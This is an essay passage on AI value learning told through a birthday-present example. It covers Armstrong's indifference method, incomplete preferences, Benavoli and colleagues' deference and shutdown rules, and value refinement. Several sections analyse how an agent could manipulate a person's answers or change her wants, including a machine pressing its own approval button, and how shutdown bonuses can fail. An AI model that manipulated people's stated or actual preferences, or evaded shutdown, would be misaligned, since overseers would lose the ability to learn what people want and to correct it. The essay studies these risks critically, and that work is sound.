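### Evidence of what she wants

*Learning values versus indifference*, another online post on the problem, describes a graph of the value an agent expects against its credence in one of two utility functions. If one end of the graph is higher than the other, the agent has a reason to push its credence towards that end. In the original birthday table both ends are at 10, so the helper only wants to learn which utility function is right. With the shoes sold out, the painter's end is at 10 and the runner's is at 4.

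Whether he would act on this depends on how he treats his friend's answer. Suppose he can ask an honest question, which she will answer truthfully, or a leading one such as "You'd love some paints, wouldn't you?" All painters say yes to the leading question, and so do three in four runners, so he has a 0.9 chance of hearing yes (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75).

If he thinks her answer is what makes her a painter or a runner, the leading question looks better. He scores it at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, compared with 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 for the honest one.

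If he treats her answer as evidence, the leading question is much worse than the honest one. After a yes, his credence that she paints is only 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and the paint set is worth about 4.7. After a no, he buys the voucher. The total is about 4.6, 3 points less than with the honest question. He could never do better with the leading question, because he could get the same result from the honest question by ignoring the answers of three out of four runners.

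A commenter on *Learning values versus indifference* points out that an agent has an incentive to manipulate people only if it treats what they say as the truth itself rather than as evidence of it. If people teach a machine about morality by pressing a button, and the machine thinks morality consists of button presses, it will try to press the button itself. It has no reason to do so if it understands that morality is only one of several possible causes of a button press.

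This seems right as long as her wants were fixed before he asked and his model of how she answers is sound. The commenter adds that nobody knows how to write down the model such a machine would need. A helper who didn't realise how many runners say yes to leading questions could deceive himself by accident, even with no motive to do so.

Armstrong's other remedy, which he calls *indifference*, doesn't require such a model. When the agent changes from utility function u to utility function v, its designers adjust its score to

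v − E[v | it changes] + E[u | it does not change]

The adjustment removes whatever the agent expected to gain or lose from the change. Before the helper asks, his best option is the voucher, worth 4. If his friend says she paints, the paint set counts as 10 − 10 + 4 = 4, and if she says she runs, the voucher counts as 4 − 4 + 4 = 4. He has no reason to influence her answer, but he also has no reason to learn it, so he won't ask if asking would spoil the surprise even slightly. *Learning values versus indifference* considers using the adjustment only to level the two ends of the graph, which would keep the desire to learn, but its author could not get this to work.

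### The sticker

Treating her answer as evidence doesn't help if the helper can change her wants. Suppose he knows that his friend paints. He could give her the paint set, which is worth 10 to her. Or he could spend a few weeks persuading her that a certain sticker is wonderful and then give her the sticker, which is worth 1 to her now but would be worth 12 after the persuasion.

If he judges by her later wants, he should persuade her, and the same reasoning would lead him to look for whatever he could most easily make her love. She would thank him sincerely, but her gratitude is weak evidence that he did the right thing, because his persuasion caused it. The problem of scale also returns, because the 12 and the 10 come from different utility functions.

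If he judges by her current wants, the sticker is worth 1 and he buys the paint set. Armstrong's condition has the same effect, since a helper who meets it can't expect his actions to change which utility function he should serve. But her current wants are a poor guide when her tastes will change whatever he does. If she is already tired of painting and will have given it up by the time she opens the present, he should take that into account.

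One compromise is to use the wants she will have later if he doesn't try to influence them. This allows for her losing interest in painting and still gives the sticker only 1. But it rules out some good presents. A friend who has never painted might love it after a few lessons, and a helper who ignored every change he caused in her wants would never pay for the lessons.

He could instead use her reflective wants, meaning what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them over. She would probably be glad of the painting lessons and object to the weeks of persuasion. This standard is the most attractive but also the hardest to apply, because he has to guess the result of thinking she hasn't done, and that result may depend on which facts she considers first or who presents them. She might even decide that 12 points of happiness are worth having, wherever they come from.

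Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it is unclear what it means for a machine to be aligned with someone whose preferences change. For a birthday present, it seems reasonable for him to allow for changes in her wants that will happen anyway, and to try to cause a change only if she would agree to it now, knowing how he meant to do it. She might well agree to painting lessons, but it is hard to imagine her agreeing to the sticker.

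### A painter and a runner

So far "painter" and "runner" have been rival guesses. Suppose instead that the helper's friend both paints and runs, and can't say which matters more to her when she has to choose. Both columns then partly describe her. The helper's credence of 0.6 no longer applies, because there is no hidden fact about which one she is.

The *small-improvement argument* is meant to show that she may be unable to choose between the paint set and the shoes even though she doesn't like them equally. She certainly prefers the paint set with a good brush to the set without one. If she had liked the original set and the shoes equally, she would therefore prefer the set with the brush to the shoes. But she still can't choose between them. So she neither preferred one of the original presents nor liked them equally, and her preferences are *incomplete*.

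The usual reply is that she may have a definite preference and not know what it is. Someone who can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier may still be unsure after adding a sock to one of them, even though each has a definite weight. If she does have a definite preference, the helper can go back to using probabilities. Her hesitation alone doesn't show whether her preferences are unknown or incomplete, but it is better evidence that they are incomplete if she has tried both activities for years and knows everything she needs to know about the presents.

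A helper can represent incomplete preferences by keeping both columns instead of averaging them. One present then counts as better than another only if it is better in both columns.

| Option | As a painter | As a runner | Is another option better in both columns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint set | 10 | −6 | No |
| Running shoes | −6 | 10 | No |
| Book voucher | 4 | 4 | No |
| No present | 0 | 0 | Yes, the voucher |

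He may therefore buy any of the three presents, but he must give one. If the brush raises the paint set's values to 11 and −5, the improved set is better than the plain one in both columns but better than the shoes in only one, as in the small-improvement argument.

Other rules give different results. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also describes a rule that allows only options that are best in at least one column. This rule excludes the voucher, as it would any hedge. Isaac Levi's rule allows any option that is best under some weighted average of the columns. That includes the voucher, which is best when painting gets a weight between 0.375 and 0.625. So even without probabilities, the helper has to decide whether compromises between her wants should count.

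A common objection to incomplete preferences is that they can lead someone through a series of swaps that leaves her worse off. His friend could exchange the improved paint set for the shoes and then the shoes for the plain set, and she would have lost a brush although neither swap was a mistake by itself. She can avoid this by refusing to swap for anything worse than something she has already given up. The objection therefore shows that she has to remember her earlier choices, not that she has to rank every pair of presents.

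### Making her choose

Companies often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this makes rational people look careless. In their model, someone who has to choose between incomparable options averages her utility functions, with weights that vary from one occasion to the next.

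Suppose the friend gives painting a weight w that averages 0.5 but depends on her mood. The paint set is then worth 16w − 6 to her and the shoes 10 − 16w, so she picks the paint set whenever w is above 0.5. Over many choices she will pick each gift some of the time, and a helper who assumes she has a single utility function will conclude that she makes mistakes.

This matters when he can let her refuse a present. If he is certain that her utility function is the even average of the two columns, he believes the paint set is worth 2 to her. She would refuse it whenever w is below 0.375, but he would see any refusal as an error, so he buys the paint set without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot in this position never defers.

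One way to tell incomparability from carelessness is to check which choices she wavers over. In their model, she never wavers when one option is better in both columns, so she always takes the voucher over nothing. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 0.1, a careless friend would turn the voucher down about 40 per cent of the time.

Benavoli and colleagues' solution is to let people say that two options are incomparable and to have the robot learn several utility functions at once. In one small demonstration, a program learned two hidden functions from 100 choices, although it recovered only how each function ranked the options. They then prove that if the person is rational, no other action is better for the robot than deferring to her, whether or not it is uncertain about her wants.

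The best reply is that this guarantee is much weaker than the original one. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the friend keeps what she has unless the proposal is better in both columns, so she refuses the paint set. Her refusal gives values of 0 and 0, while buying the set outright gives 10 and −6. Neither result is better in both columns, so the helper may let her decide, but he may equally well ignore her. Forcing her to choose also does the most damage when the robot is certain of what she wants, and they already think nobody should build such a robot. A robot that made her choose but stayed uncertain might still defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore have a good case for letting people say "I can't compare these", but they haven't shown that doing so will keep a machine under control.

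Benavoli and colleagues propose a stricter rule for shutting a robot down. Designers could give the robot a bonus for obeying an instruction to shut down, but the bonus would have to be larger than anything it could gain by disobeying, and those gains can add up over many tasks. An infinite bonus would make every obedient option infinitely good, so the robot couldn't choose between them. Their rule therefore has the robot compare its options first by whether they obey the instruction, and use their other merits only to break ties. The helper follows the same kind of rule when he leaves in the shop whatever his friend refuses.

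They acknowledge that this works best for clear instructions. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because any journey carries some risk of killing someone. They leave the question of how to build such priorities into a real system for later.

### Working out what one wants

Someone with unsettled wants may be able to settle some of them by thinking. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for this kind of thinking. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first each thinks he can gain only at the other's expense. They then work out that the arborist wants it for the seeds and the baker for the rind, so each can have everything he cares about.

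They call this *value refinement*, which means dividing an option into more specific versions and evaluating each one. Suppose the friend values "a paint set" at 10 without having thought about whether she would prefer watercolours or oils. She expects that one would be worth 13 to her and the other 7, and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. Asking for a paint set now gives her an expected value of 10, but if she first works out which kind she prefers, she can ask for that and get 13.

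The proof is short. If the two versions turn out to be worth u₁ and u₂, and she would otherwise get the first with probability q, then

max(u₁, u₂) ≥ q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂

The left side is larger whenever the two values differ and q is strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore requires some chance that the versions differ. It also requires a *reflection principle*, under which she doesn't expect thinking to change the value of a paint set on average. Under these conditions, free refinement of her best option has a positive expected value.

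Thinking takes effort, so London and Mohseni add a rule for when to stop. If the first refinement of an agent's values adds 3 points, the second 1.5 and the third 0.75, and each takes 1 point of effort, the agent should stop after two. They conclude that a rational agent should first refine its values and then maximise.

London and Mohseni distinguish refinement from gaining information because refinement changes how someone describes her options and can help even in conflicts where extra information would hurt. That is a real difference, even if one could also say that she is finding out how much she would like watercolours. But the theorem still relies on her being able to choose between the versions. If the shop sold only sealed boxes, she couldn't choose watercolours even if she knew she preferred them.

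The reflection principle also leaves out many of the ways wants can be unsettled. London and Mohseni set aside experiences that transform what someone values, and model only people who are working out more precisely what they already care about. Their theorem therefore gives the friend a reason to think about paints, but it doesn't settle whether she should let someone persuade her to love stickers.

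London and Mohseni also have a result for people who can't weigh one value against another. Suppose the friend is still torn between painting and running, and the helper thinks more carefully about "running shoes". He realises he could buy plain white ones with a set of fabric paints, which might be worth 11 in both columns. This present would then be better than every other whatever weight she gives to painting, so nobody has to decide on a weight. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of revealing an option like this, provided the agent doesn't rule out the possibility beforehand. This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the chance may be tiny. It is still good advice to look for such a present before choosing between her two interests.

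### Being a good friend

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether satisfying preferences is the right aim. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. The friend may have had no view about paint sets and running shoes until somebody asked her. She then thinks about how much she enjoys colour and how much she wants to get fit, and forms a preference. If so, the helper's question partly creates her preference, and he can't treat her answer only as evidence of one she already had.

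They also argue that a single utility function doesn't account for values that a person can't weigh against each other, that a rational agent doesn't have to maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory provides no way to judge which preferences are acceptable. They think a machine should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

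The equivalent for the helper is to act as a good friend would. This settles the sticker case, because a good friend doesn't spend weeks changing someone's tastes to make her easier to buy for, even if she would end up with 12 points instead of 10. He also knows to listen when she says no, even without a complete ranking of her wants.

A defender of preferences could reply that the friend's dislike of manipulation is itself a preference. If being manipulated is worth −20 to her, the sticker is the worse choice even without any appeal to friendship. This works if the helper goes by her present wants. But if he goes by her later wants, he can remove the −20 by also persuading her not to mind being manipulated. So the defender still needs a reason to prefer one standard to the other, and the numbers in the table don't provide one.

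A stronger reply is that the role leaves most of the original problem unsolved. A good friend tries to give her something she will like, so he has to estimate what she likes and how bad a mistake would be. Knowing that he should act as a good friend does not settle whether he should buy the voucher or the paint set when he is 60 per cent sure that she paints. People also disagree about what good friends do, and some would think it rude to ask what she wants while others would think it rude not to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, not as a decisive argument for any one claim. Their case is most convincing as a limit on how the helper may try to please his friend. Within that limit, he still needs something like the birthday table to choose a present.
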